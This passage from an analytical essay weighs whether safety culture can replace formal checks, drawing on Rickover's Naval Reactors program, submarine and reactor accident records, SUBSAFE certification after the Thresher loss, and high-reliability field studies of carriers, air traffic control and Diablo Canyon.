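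Rickover declined to judge what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island, because the facts were incomplete and there might be lawsuits over who should pay. He described how his own program worked and warned the subcommittee against copying just one piece of it. An admiral whose conventionally powered ships had serious engineering problems had once asked him for his procedure for identifying faulty equipment, expecting it to solve them. It did not, Rickover explained, because each element of a successful program depends on all the others.

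That is close to the complement claim, and perhaps stronger, because it implies that a check may be almost useless outside its original setting. One anecdote can't establish this, and anyone defending an unpopular program has a reason to insist that critics take all of it or none.

Rickover gave conservative design as much weight as people or inspections. Naval reactors use ordinary water as a coolant because engineers know its properties well. Designers plan for the worst credible conditions rather than the probable ones, and add spare equipment so that one failure won't damage the reactor. When people pressed him to reduce radiation shielding, he answered that removing 100 tons of it would make a typical submarine only 2 percent lighter and raise the crew's radiation exposure tenfold. A plant with such margins will tolerate some errors by careless operators and inspectors. Part of the program's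 safety record is therefore due to reactor design rather than to culture or checks.

In both the article and the testimony, Rickover argued that when people share responsibility, nobody has it. He reminded the subcommittee of Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, the corrupt politicians who ran New York City around 1870, standing in a circle with each man pointing to his neighbor. To avoid this, he had insisted on a single post in charge of both the Navy's and the Atomic Energy Commission's parts of the program. He thought the program would also fail if different people ran research, construction, training and repair.

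This rule seems to clash with concurrence and with the program's insistence that reactor safety is everyone's job, but one person is still responsible for each action. In another statement, which NASA's team printed, Rickover wrote that a person may share responsibility with others, "but your portion is not diminished". The two statements don't quite match, but a manager could follow both by making one named person responsible for each decision.

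### Doing without a safety department

This view of responsibility explains why Naval Reactors has no department in charge of safety. If it had one, an engineer could leave safety to that department. The general manager at Knolls warned his staff that the people who do the work remain primarily responsible for reactor safety, even when outsiders review it.

NASA found that Naval Reactors did not need a separate safety office. This is the best evidence from the program that conviction can replace a formal control, because the judgment came from outsiders and many hazardous organizations consider such an office indispensable. The strength of this evidence depends on what Naval Reactors actually gave up by not having one.

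Headquarters does have a Reactor Safety and Analysis section, one of about 25. Its staff produce the safety analyses that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews, keep up with civilian safety rules, and advise the other sections. The section head has no equipment to deliver, so he has less reason than his colleagues to trade technical requirements against cost. The section has an equal voice in decisions but no special veto.

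Like any other section that has to concur, the safety section can hold up an action until the director settles the dispute. A serious weakness is that whoever writes a letter first decides whether the safety section must concur or will only receive a copy. An engineer who fails to notice that a change affects safety might not send it to the people most likely to notice. The program relies on the other reviewers to catch the omission, and their review is another formal check.

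| What a safety department commonly does | Who does it at Naval Reactors |
|---|---|
| Writes safety requirements | The engineers responsible for each system or component |
| Reviews proposed changes | Every affected section, often including Reactor Safety and Analysis |
| Inspects daily work | Field offices that report to the director |
| Audits compliance | Headquarters engineers and, on ships, an outside examining board |
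| Answers for safety as a whole | The director |

Naval Reactors has no safety department, but it kept the checks that such a department would carry out. The case therefore doesn't support the strong claim that safety culture can replace formal checks, because that would take evidence from an organization that dropped the checks themselves.

Some evidence supports the weaker claim that good people need somewhat fewer checks. When headquarters engineers review a new design, they don't normally redo the laboratories' calculations in depth. If they want that done, they have one laboratory check the other's work. A ship's three senior officers are exempt from requalification. Checks can also be excessive. The first land prototype had so many automatic safety interlocks that it would not stay running, and Rickover disabled some of them. In each case, though, other checks remained. Both laboratories'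 designs still go through reactor tests, and the senior officers had to pass examinations to get their jobs.

Spreading safety work over 25 sections makes sense only if the engineers in each section know enough to recognize a hazard and care enough to raise it. With indifferent staff, the same structure could leave nobody looking after safety. A good culture may therefore be a precondition for doing without a safety department, but it isn't the only one. The contractors that run the laboratories earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, which removes one reason to hurry. The technical specifications also include safety rules, which cover part of a safety department's work. The same NASA team that found a safety office unnecessary at Naval Reactors advised its own agency to strengthen its independent safety organizations. The Navy's SUBSAFE program has a separate office to verify compliance.

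The three lines model, with its separate risk department and internal auditors, keeps these jobs further apart. Like the risk department and the auditors, members of the field offices and the examining board don't work for the people they inspect. However, a company's auditors normally report to its board of directors, which can overrule the chief executive. At Naval Reactors most of the inspectors report to the director, who also has to get ships to sea. An internal auditor would also see a conflict of interest in engineers auditing compliance with requirements they wrote.

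People in a risk department may know less about the work than the managers they oversee, and those managers may assume that anything the department lets through is safe. Naval Reactors avoids much of this problem by using engineers as inspectors, but this leaves few people who can tell the director that his whole approach is wrong.

### Costs and criticisms

Rickover could be contemptuous of people he thought ignorant. When an officer about to run a large federal agency asked for half an hour to learn how, Rickover told him that he couldn't learn to be king in half an hour and shouldn't waste his time. Former candidates have described being interviewed in chairs with shortened front legs and being sent to a closet to think after a bad answer. Navy boards twice passed him over for promotion to rear admiral, and he reached that rank in 1953 only after members of Congress intervened. He told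 the House subcommittee that Congress had supported him fully for more than thirty years, but that the Navy and the Defense Department had been less consistent.

An abrasive leader can damage safety, because people who fear humiliation may withhold bad news. Mandatory reports and written dissents reduce this risk somewhat, but nobody can know how many warnings people still withheld from Rickover.

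The program also depended heavily on Rickover, who interviewed the officers, reviewed the results of inspections, read the captains' letters and went on the first sea trials of every nuclear ship. He stayed in charge until he was in his eighties. His principle of checking up was applied least to himself, since the main independent check on him was outside review of the ships' safety. Under "Facing the Facts" he warned that managers who have spent years on a project become possessive and find it hard to admit mistakes. This fairly describes the danger of a founder staying for more than three decades, which the eight-year term limits. The program has kept its good record under his successors, so the record didn't depend on him personally, but they have also kept most of his authority.

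Long hours are another drawback. "Hard Work" is one of the nine principles, and Rickover thought it could make up for many other shortcomings. In their first five weeks at a training reactor, students spent 12 hours a day at the site. In 2003 the staff spent about 36 hours evaluating a problem with one circuit, then worked overtime to design a permanent repair. Tired people make mistakes that dedication can't prevent, and an organization that admires long hours may make more of its people tired.

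The workload and the time at sea also make it hard to keep people. Nearly all the Navy's nuclear jobs in 1979 were on ships, and Rickover wanted enlisted men to stay qualified for ordinary Navy work so that they could spend a reasonable share of their time ashore. He expected more of them to leave otherwise. Since 1969, Congress has authorized extra pay for nuclear officers who agree to stay.

The ideal of owning a job for life fits headquarters much better than the fleet, where some people leave after one enlistment. The frequent examinations on ships may partly be a way to make up for the experience lost when they leave, although the danger of running a reactor at sea would be reason enough to examine the crew.

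## What the accident records of reactors and submarines can show

Defenders of Naval Reactors' methods usually begin with its safety record. Houston told senators in April 2026 that naval nuclear propulsion is "incredibly complex and unforgiving", and the program has used it for more than seventy years without a reactor accident. How much this proves depends on how many accidents a less careful program would have had. The Navy's submarine hulls are a better test, because the Navy changed its rules for them on a known date.

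### Zero accidents in 7,700 reactor-years

The 5,400 reactor-years that NASA's team reported in 2003 had grown to more than 7,600 by the end of 2024, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. The latest official figure is more than 7,700, from *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, a military news release that DVIDS published in August 2025. Officials also cite distance, which had passed 179 million miles by April 2026 according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). Time in operation is the better measure because reactors can also fail in port.

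A clean record limits how high the true accident rate could be. If accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of having none in T reactor-years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/T, with 95 percent confidence. For 5,400 reactor-years, the limit is one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 103 reactors, about the size of the Navy's in 2003, would have an accident every 17 or 18 years on average.

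For 7,700 reactor-years, the limit is one accident per 2,570 reactor-years, or one every 27 years with today's 96 reactors. The table shows the probability of an accident-free record at several possible accident rates.

| True accident rate | Chance of no accidents in 7,700 reactor-years | Average time between accidents with 96 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 reactor-years | 0.05% | 10 years |
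| 1 in 2,570 | 5% | 27 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46% | 104 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93% | About 1,000 years |

The Navy's reactors almost certainly have fewer than one accident per 1,000 years of operation. But their record is too short to reliably distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one ten times lower. To bring the upper limit on the estimated rate down to 1 in 10,000, the Navy would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take its present fleet another 230 years.

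The calculation also assumes that the rate has never changed, which is probably wrong. Crews and designers have learned a lot since the 1950s, and standards could also have slipped. To judge only the present organization, one might count just the last ten years, or about 960 reactor-years. The upper limit would then be one accident per 320 reactor-years, or one every three or four years. People generally believe the rate is lower than that because of what they know about the program's engineering and inspections, not because of the accident count.

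### What counts as an accident

The program itself decides what to call a reactor accident. It claims that no release of radioactivity from its work has ever harmed people or the environment. A leak could occur without meeting the program's definition of an accident or contradicting this claim. In 1989, for example, a news agency reported that the submarine USS Guardfish had lost reactor coolant off Oregon in 1973. A 1996 catalogue of nuclear ship accidents from NKS, a Nordic nuclear safety research body, has an entry for 1954 headed "US Navy Reactor Accident?", although its author warned that some of his assessments might be wrong.

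Secrecy makes the American navy's record of zero reactor accidents harder to check. GAO found that no incident had damaged fuel, but that finding covered only the training reactors ashore, and nobody outside the government has done the same for ships. Still, a large accident would have been hard to hide for decades. The Soviet navy was more secretive than the American one, and Russia still hadn't declassified the records for 1961 to 1985 when a journalist prepared to go to court over them in 2003. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003) reports that by then Bellona, an environmental group, had already used open sources to identify at least 15 Soviet submarines that had reactor accidents.

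There is also some physical evidence. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the whole fleet released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in every year since 1971. This is the Navy's own figure, but past Environmental Protection Agency surveys of American harbors were consistent with the Navy's results. Monitoring would probably have detected a major release in an American port, but it might have missed reactor core damage that was contained inside the ship.

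### An Army reactor and the Soviet fleet

Two programs besides the Navy's show that small reactors have accidents. If such reactors rarely had accidents even when run carelessly, the Navy's record would mean little.

The US Army ran a small experimental power reactor called SL-1 in the Idaho desert, on the same federal reservation as the Navy's prototype reactors. On January 3, 1961, somebody pulled its central control rod too far out of the core. The rod absorbs neutrons, which holds back the chain reaction. According to Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*, power reached nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times what the reactor was built to produce, in a pulse that lasted about four thousandths of a second. The steam explosion killed all three operators. The accident, covered in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report*, is still the only known fatal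 reactor accident in the United States.

Nelson (1961), who led the investigation, wrote in *Report on the SL-1 Incident* that before the accident, the strips of neutron-absorbing material in the reactor's core had been deteriorating and the control rods had been getting worse at shutting the reactor down. He added that neither problem was necessarily a direct cause.

Robert Wilson, one of the atomic energy commissioners, told Congress that June that future designs would not let a reactor go critical when a single rod moved, as Idaho National Laboratory (2024) recounts in a history of the site. He blamed the contractor for letting unqualified people make operating decisions, and he wanted independent groups to appraise every reactor periodically. SL-1 had been weak in its design, its people and its checks, so the accident can't show which of these remedies would have prevented it. It does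 show that a bad design and a wrong movement can kill operators even when their own lives depend on being careful.

The Soviet navy had many more accidents than the American one, but the count depends on how an accident is defined. Kochetkov, Barabanova and Barchukov count eight severe Soviet accidents in *Health Effects of Onboard Radiation Accidents in the Soviet Nuclear Submarines*. Five involved a failure to remove heat from the core, and three involved an uncontrolled partial chain reaction. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* describes the worst. Eight men died of radiation sickness after repairing a cooling failure on K-19 in 1961, and nine died after a coolant failure on K-27 in 1968. In 1985, a chain reaction during refueling near Vladivostok caused a steam explosion that killed ten workers on K-431.

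Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two navies. If both fleets had run the same number of reactor-years at the same accident rate, the chance of all eight severe accidents being Soviet would be 1 in 256. Most Soviet submarines had two reactors, so the Soviet fleet may have accumulated more reactor-years than the American one. Even if it had twice as many, the chance would be only about 4 percent.

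The reasons for the difference are harder to establish. *Innovation decision making in high-risk organizations* (2014), a historical study by Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, compared the two countries' attack submarine programs between 1970 and 1996. According to its publisher's summary, Oxford University Press' *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (2014), the Soviet navy knew it was behind and pushed its submarines to the limit to catch up. It developed several types at once, including the very fast, deep-diving Alfa class. The Alfas were so unreliable that the navy retired all but one in 1990 and replaced the last one's reactor with a conventional one.

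The American navy mostly made small changes to existing designs, such as adding vertical missile tubes to the Los Angeles class. Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008), in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, called this a "platform strategy", in which engineers keep a proven base and change it one module at a time. According to the publisher's summary, the American program also had more open communication, more widely shared power, and decision makers who had to deal with several groups, such as shipyards and Congress. The last reason it gives is the strong safety culture that Rickover instilled.

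This is one of the few comparisons of two navies that explicitly credits culture, but it offers four explanations for a single difference between two programs, and any of them could be the main one. None of the four is inspection, and the comparison doesn't show whether Soviet inspectors were absent, incompetent or ignored. It does show that submarine reactors are dangerous enough for a long clean record to be meaningful.

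### Other reasons for a clean record

The most important alternative explanation is the reactors' design, whose wide margins Rickover described to Congress. According to Mueller and colleagues, an American naval reactor could release its radioactive material only if the fuel melted and the all-welded system around it also broke open. The protective covering on the fuel corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year in seawater, and flooding would cool the core further. NASA's team also noted that designers build the plants to withstand the shock of battle. However, Naval Reactors' own engineers chose and enforced these margins, so the design is itself partly a product of the organization's culture and checks.

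Stable technology explains less of Naval Reactors' safety record than it seems to. By its 75th anniversary the program had operated 273 reactor plants of 33 designs, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*, or a new design about every two years. But most were variations on the pressurized-water reactor. The second American nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, began with a sodium-cooled reactor, and after trouble with it Rickover chose pressurized water for the whole fleet. The Soviet navy kept trying liquid metal, including on K-27 and the Alfas. Pressurized water doesn't guarantee safety, though, because K-19 also used it and had a reactor accident.

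Naval Reactors has no competitors and doesn't sell electricity, so nobody there is tempted to skip maintenance to protect profits. The Soviet navy had no commercial competitors either, but military rivalry tempted it to compromise on safety. The American navy faced the same rivalry, but it was in the lead.

The British and French navies have never had a reactor accident either, according to the World Nuclear Association. Britain started with American technology, but France developed its own. Their fleets are much smaller than the American one, so their clean records are weaker evidence. Still, if three navies with different organizations have all avoided accidents, Rickover's system may not be the only one that works. All three use formal procedures and trained crews, so their records don't support the claim that culture can replace checks.

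### The loss of USS Thresher

The submarine hulls, unlike the reactors, have an accident record from before the rules changed. USS Thresher was the first of a new class that was faster and quieter than earlier boats and could dive deeper. She sank about 200 miles off New England on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive just after a long stay in a shipyard.

*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a House committee, describes what the Navy thinks happened to the submarine Thresher. The boat had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, but only as far as it could without delaying the ship. About 14 percent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. At least one joint probably failed and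 flooded the engine room, where the crew couldn't reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew then tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

Some experts dispute the beginning of this account. Cox (2018) explains in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that a leak at that depth would have been extremely loud, and recordings of the sinking contain no such noise. A letter published by the USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* argues from underwater listening data that an electrical failure came first and stopped the reactor's cooling pumps, which shut the reactor down. If so, the bad joints didn't sink Thresher,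 although they were still dangerous.

In both accounts, the reactor shut down when the crew most needed power. Shutting down protects a reactor, but a submarine that is too heavy needs propulsion to climb. The Navy reasonably doesn't count Thresher as a reactor accident, so a record of no reactor accidents doesn't show that nobody died because a reactor stopped.

In Sullivan's account, ultrasonic tests found that one joint in seven was bad, and the boat went to sea anyway. The shipyard fitted the testing around its schedule, and no rule made the boat's departure depend on the results. Lack of concern isn't an obvious explanation. Seventeen of the dead were civilians, whom Cox describes as shipyard technicians, and they risked their own lives on the repairs by joining the test dive. This counts against the claim that people who care enough don't need checks, although nobody knows whether the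 men aboard had worked on the joints or seen the test results.

### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

The Navy restricted the depth of all its submarines while it investigated. It created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the sinking, and issued the certification criterion that December. It changed the criterion 37 times before turning it into a manual in 1974.

The SUBSAFE program's rules cover every structure, system and component that keeps water out of the submarine or lets the crew bring it back up. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors.

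Suppose a shipyard is replacing a length of seawater pipe inside the boundary. Before anyone cuts the old pipe, the yard opens a "re-entry control" document that identifies the work and the standards it must meet. The yard has to show that it bought the right metal and installed it. The welder signs a form for each weld, an inspector records the results of a test for flaws inside the metal, and others record a pressure test. Everyone who authorizes, performs or certifies the work signs by name. Another group reviews the records independently, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine.

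These records are objective quality evidence, which Naval Reactors also requires. Sullivan told the committee that the Navy can't certify a submarine without them, however skilled the workers were. Even an excellent weld therefore fails if its form is missing. But someone can forge a form, as a later case of falsified steel tests showed.

At the end of a long maintenance period, the shipyard and the Navy office that supervises it each formally state that the work complies. Auditors examine a sample of the work on that submarine, including some of the installed equipment. Other audits periodically examine whole organizations, including shipyards, engineering offices, the fleet and Navy headquarters. The program manager then presents the complete package to a senior official, who confirms that everyone concurs and deals with any dissent before certifying the submarine for sea trials. A second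 review follows the trials before the submarine can operate without restrictions. Afterward, inspectors periodically check that age and corrosion haven't undone the work.

Three offices share the power to make these decisions, and none reports to another. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. A technical authority sets the standards and alone can approve exceptions to them. The safety and quality assurance office audits everyone for compliance. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), a presentation by a retired rear admiral, shows all three feeding into a certification authority.

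Suppose a submarine is six weeks late and some of its pipe has the wrong wall thickness. The program manager wants to sail but can't accept the pipe. The technical authority can accept it after assessing the risk, but isn't responsible for delivering the ship. The safety office can't relax the standard, but it can find out whether the yard has hidden other pipe like it. At Naval Reactors, the director has all of these powers and depends on written dissent and his own long term in office to keep them in balance. SUBSAFE relies instead on dividing them among separate offices. Under SUBSAFE, it would have been much harder for Thresher to sail without resolving the problem with its joints, because the test results would have gone to people who weren't responsible for the schedule.

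### Losses before and after

Sullivan told the committee that the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years, and has lost one since. The U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, puts the deaths from the earlier losses at 454. The submarine lost since 1963, USS Scorpion, sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion didn't have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy has never lost a submarine that did.

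At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 more submarines between 1963 and 2026. The 48 years before SUBSAFE are about 43 percent of the whole period. If the rate had never changed and each of the 17 losses was equally likely to fall in any year, the chance that at least 16 would fall in those 48 years would be about 1 in 66,000.

But the pre-SUBSAFE rate is a poor baseline, since it includes two world wars and boats with gasoline engines. Cox lists only three commissioned submarines lost by accident between the end of the Second World War and SUBSAFE, which were Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958, and Thresher. A fair comparison would also leave out Thresher. The Navy created SUBSAFE because Thresher sank, so the earlier period was bound to end with a loss.

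| Losses counted | Before SUBSAFE | Since SUBSAFE | Chance of so lopsided a split if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-combat losses since 1915 | 16 | 1 | 1 in 66,000 |
| Accidental losses since 1946 | 3 | 1 | 1 in 31 |
| Accidental losses since 1946, without Thresher | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9 |
| Flooding and deep-dive losses since 1915, without Thresher | 4 | 0 | 1 in 29 |

The last row counts only the kinds of accident that SUBSAFE is supposed to prevent. Excluding losses in combat, to friendly fire or at a pier, Cox lists 18 commissioned submarines that sank or were wrecked by accident between 1915 and April 1963. Five collided with other ships, which SUBSAFE would have done little to prevent, and five ran aground. Only five, including Thresher, clearly flooded through a failure of the boat itself or sank in a deep test dive. One was lost to a fire and battery explosions, and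 two disappeared for unknown reasons.

Counting calendar years is also imprecise, since the number of submarines and the time each spends at sea have changed a lot, but the answer doesn't depend much on such details. The drop is probably real, and the evidence that SUBSAFE caused it is far weaker than the 1 in 66,000 figure implies. Without other information, a reader might think it a bit more likely than not that certification prevented at least one sinking. Knowing that a tenth or more of a submarine's joints could be bad makes this considerably more likely.

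The loss of Scorpion makes the count harder to interpret. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs SUBSAFE, says that she sank for unknown reasons. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the original court of inquiry examined 76 witnesses and discarded the theory of a Soviet attack. It put a torpedo accident first among the possible causes, but neither the court nor the experts who studied photographs of the wreck reached a firm conclusion. Scorpion's lack of a certificate is therefore weak evidence for SUBSAFE, since nobody can show that certification would have saved her.

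The count also leaves out accidents that nearly became losses. In 1969 the diesel submarine USS Chopper lost electrical power during an exercise off Cuba and plunged almost vertically until her bow reached 1,011 feet, more than twice her test depth of 400 feet. The dive strained her hull so badly that the Navy retired her. The same year, the unfinished USS Guitarro flooded and sank at a pier in a California shipyard. Neither appears in the Navy's total of one loss since 1963, which would have doubled if Chopper had been lost or if the definition of a loss had included Guitarro.

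### What else changed

SUBSAFE was one of many changes after Thresher. Cox describes a top-to-bottom review of submarine design, construction, training and operation. The fleet was also changing for other reasons. Nuclear submarines don't need to take in air for their engines, and air intake failures had sunk S-5 in 1920 and Squalus in 1939. Nuclear submarines also spend much less time on the surface, where ships had collided with earlier submarines. The Navy later added a separate safety program for submarines steered by electronic controls, this time before an accident prompted it.

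SUBSAFE changed the culture as well as the checks, so the before-and-after comparison is less useful for separating their effects. Everyone in the submarine part of the Naval Sea Systems Command attends annual training about Thresher. They watch a video and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. Sullivan listed this training, non-negotiable requirements and repeated audits as the ways the Navy keeps its safety culture, and didn't claim that any one of them would work alone.

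The sequence of events is still some evidence that formal checks mattered. The submarine force before 1963 already had brave, highly trained volunteers who went to sea in the boats they maintained, and it still lost boats. After Thresher, the Navy added mostly paperwork, testing and people with the authority to say no. Grief may have made people more careful for a while, and it surely made them more willing to accept the new rules.

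### Complacency in the 1980s

Twenty years later, that care had faded. In 1984 the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE to see whether people were still disciplined enough. In September 1985 it made the safety and quality assurance office an independent organization. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and several components had also failed. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior submarine experts to examine the program, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent.

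They found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", in Sullivan's words. People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements and become lax about tracking each submarine's configuration. Eccles still lists complacency, along with ignorance and arrogance, among the main threats to the program.

No certified submarine sank during those years. The remaining checks and the design margins may have made up for the weaker culture, or the Navy may have been lucky, and one short period is too little evidence to tell which. The episode is also some evidence against the idea that a good culture sustains itself. The people involved were the direct successors of those who had lost friends on Thresher, and they worked in an organization founded in response to the sinking, yet their standards slipped. They don't appear to have noticed until auditors checked.

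But the formal system was in place throughout, and it didn't prevent the decline either. When everyone treats a requirement as a goal, it stays in the manual and people still sign the forms. Finding out how far the signatures could be trusted took auditors with more independence and a group of people outside the daily work who knew submarines well enough to judge what they saw.

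## Field studies of organisations that run hazardous operations

The Berkeley researchers who developed the idea of the high-reliability organization (HRO) watched people run aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They could see how people treat a rule on an ordinary shift, when nobody expects an audit, which accident records can't show. The group is best known for finding that people in these places set rank aside when it matters and adapt quickly to surprises. The same field reports also describe a great many formal checks, so the findings don't show that a good enough team can do without the rulebook.

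### Aircraft carriers

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports on two nuclear-powered carriers, USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise. The research team followed them under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea, and one member also watched the sea trials of a third ship. The team wrote for the Navy's war college journal and thanked the Navy as their host. These ties may have softened their criticism of the Navy, though they did criticize it.

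The researchers were puzzled by how well the ships ran with so little experience aboard. About half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months. Air traffic control and electric companies, which the group was also studying, put great weight on stable teams and long experience.

Much of an aircraft carrier runs on formal orders and salutes, as the researchers expected, but flight operations don't. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must stop operations, without asking anyone, if something looks dangerous. A superior may review the decision later, but nobody punishes a sailor for being wrong. Officers from different units settle the next day's flying by arguing in person and by telephone, and a senior officer rarely has to give an order. Rank still helps because promotion follows known rules, which gives officers little reason to hoard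 information or undermine one another.

Little of what the crew knew about running the whole deck was on paper. The Navy's standard flying manuals, known as NATOPS, prohibited actions that had gone wrong before, and the team called them "the book of historical errors". The manuals didn't explain how to fit thousands of tasks together. Crews learned that at sea, and chief petty officers, the senior enlisted sailors, carried the knowledge from ship to ship. The researchers concluded that procedures and regulations were necessary but far from sufficient.

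The checks on landings stayed in force. A landing jet catches a steel cable with a hook on its tail, and the crew must set four engines below deck for that aircraft's speed and weight. Setting them for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the hook, and setting them for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, people at two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people listen in. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors thought there had been six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet over twenty years.

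The crew made this check on every landing, however much they trusted the people at the engines. Nobody recorded the wrong settings that were caught in time, so we don't know how often the check saved an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues credited both the repetition and the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs. Their explanation is a version of the claim that safety culture complements formal checks, since a listener who knows the job is more likely to notice a wrong number.

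Other formal controls applied before a ship deployed. The crew spent many weeks qualifying the deck, starting with single aircraft and slowly adding more, and referees evaluated the ship. The sailor's power to stop operations is also a formal rule, because it binds officers who would rather keep flying. Flight crews kept these formal checks even when they set aside the chain of command.

The study also described a case in which a formal check weakened. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training, so the crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise. The risks to people and equipment visibly rose, and the referees who were supposed to judge the ship changed their evaluation to compensate. The researchers thought the Navy's "can-do" attitude made it slow to admit that a ship wasn't ready, so pride in the job pushed people toward risk. Enterprise also ran aground on Bishop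 Rock, off San Diego, perhaps partly because someone had combined two exercises into one. Roberts noted that the ship's bridge was run more traditionally than the flight deck and would have benefited from a similar rule about speaking up.

Naval aviators were skilled and brave before they had standard manuals, but in 1954, their worst year, the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and more than 500 people in accidents. The Navy introduced standard manuals, under a program called NATOPS, in 1961, and losses fell greatly over the following decades. The manuals explain only part of this decline, because losses had begun to fall earlier and the Navy was also introducing angled flight decks and better landing aids.

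### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work with wider safety margins than carrier crews do. They must keep aircraft a fixed distance apart, such as five miles, and Rochlin and colleagues thought these distances strongly favoured safety. Controllers' equipment changes slowly, and few of them leave the job.

In 1991, La Porte and Paula Consolini described how air traffic controllers respond when traffic builds up. Other controllers gather behind the busy one, watch for conflicts and offer advice, and a skilled colleague may have more influence than the supervisor. The helpers organize themselves without waiting for an order, but their aim is to keep aircraft the required distance apart.

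IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, attributes the reliability of air traffic control largely to people who can adapt to changing situations. It represents controllers, so it has an interest in that view. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between HRO theory and practice in a case study of air traffic control, so the federation's account may describe controllers at their best.

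### Diablo Canyon

The Berkeley researchers found far more paperwork at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. Starting in the autumn of 1989, they spent about six months there, usually in groups of two or three for a few days at a time. They interviewed more than 100 people, surveyed the staff, sat in on meetings and watched shift changes and refueling. Paul Schulman, who studied maintenance, reported that the plant had more than 4,500 procedures and that the number was growing by about 10 percent a year.

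*Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) found that about 125 of the plant's 1,100 staff positions were in quality and safety oversight, at an estimated cost of $100,000 each, or $12.5 million in all. La Porte and Thomas had expected the company to do only the minimum the law required. Some oversight groups reported to the plant manager and others to executives 200 miles away in San Francisco, which made it harder for a manager to hide problems. The groups competed to find mistakes in each other's work. About 130 times a year, the plant also convened a special group to find out why something had failed.

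Staff assumed that any procedure might contain a flaw and became uneasy when one looked perfect. They acted on their conviction by writing, testing and rewriting the rules.

Outside inspectors also strongly influenced the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept two professionals there, too few to find most problems among as many as 2,000 workers. It therefore punished the plant much more severely for problems inspectors found than for those the staff reported. After an inspector found a small error in a seven-year-old engineering drawing, the commission imposed a large fine and made the plant review all its drawings. A shutdown cost about $2.4 million a day for each reactor. One radiation manager handed visiting inspectors a list of the plant's worst problems and asked them to check whether his solutions were working. Naval Reactors uses a similar incentive when it criticizes a shipyard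 for missing faults in its own assessment.

La Porte and Thomas warn against overestimating the threat's effect, because the commission rarely used its full power and the staff took great professional pride in their work. But a threat can work without being carried out, and staff at all levels grudgingly admitted that they did some things they might not have done without the inspectors. The researchers never saw the plant operate without inspectors, so they couldn't measure how much of the effort would have continued.

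Diablo Canyon can also be roughly compared with the carriers. Many of its staff had worked together for years and knew each other's strengths, while carrier crews were often strangers who relied on simpler and more stable rules. Yet the plant had more formal checks than the ships, the opposite of what we would expect if trust and experience replaced them. The same utility's fossil-fuel plant, which the team also studied, had far fewer oversight groups than Diablo Canyon. The amount of checking seems to have depended more on the danger and the demands of regulators than on the quality of the staff.

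### Submarines and the five traits

In 1995, Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender argued that a strong shared culture lets a nuclear submarine's crew combine strict central control with good judgment on the spot. They drew on personal experience rather than a period of observation; Bierly had been a submarine officer.

According to *Summary of Episode 11 on Bierly and Spender*, the notes to a podcast, a speaker with long experience of high-risk systems thought the article left out much of what nuclear operators do, including internal and external audits, letters to the Admiral, critiques, certifications and standard operating procedures. People who have spent years inside such a system may take its audits for granted and write instead about what seems special.

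In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published the most influential summary of this research. They reread earlier studies, without doing new fieldwork, and asked what people in reliable organizations do from moment to moment. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a short guide to the paper, describes this change of focus as a move from structure to cognition. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists the five traits that Weick and his colleagues found. The last column of the table gives a formal check that supports each trait in the organizations described so far.

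| Trait | What people do | A formal check that supports it |
|---|---|---|
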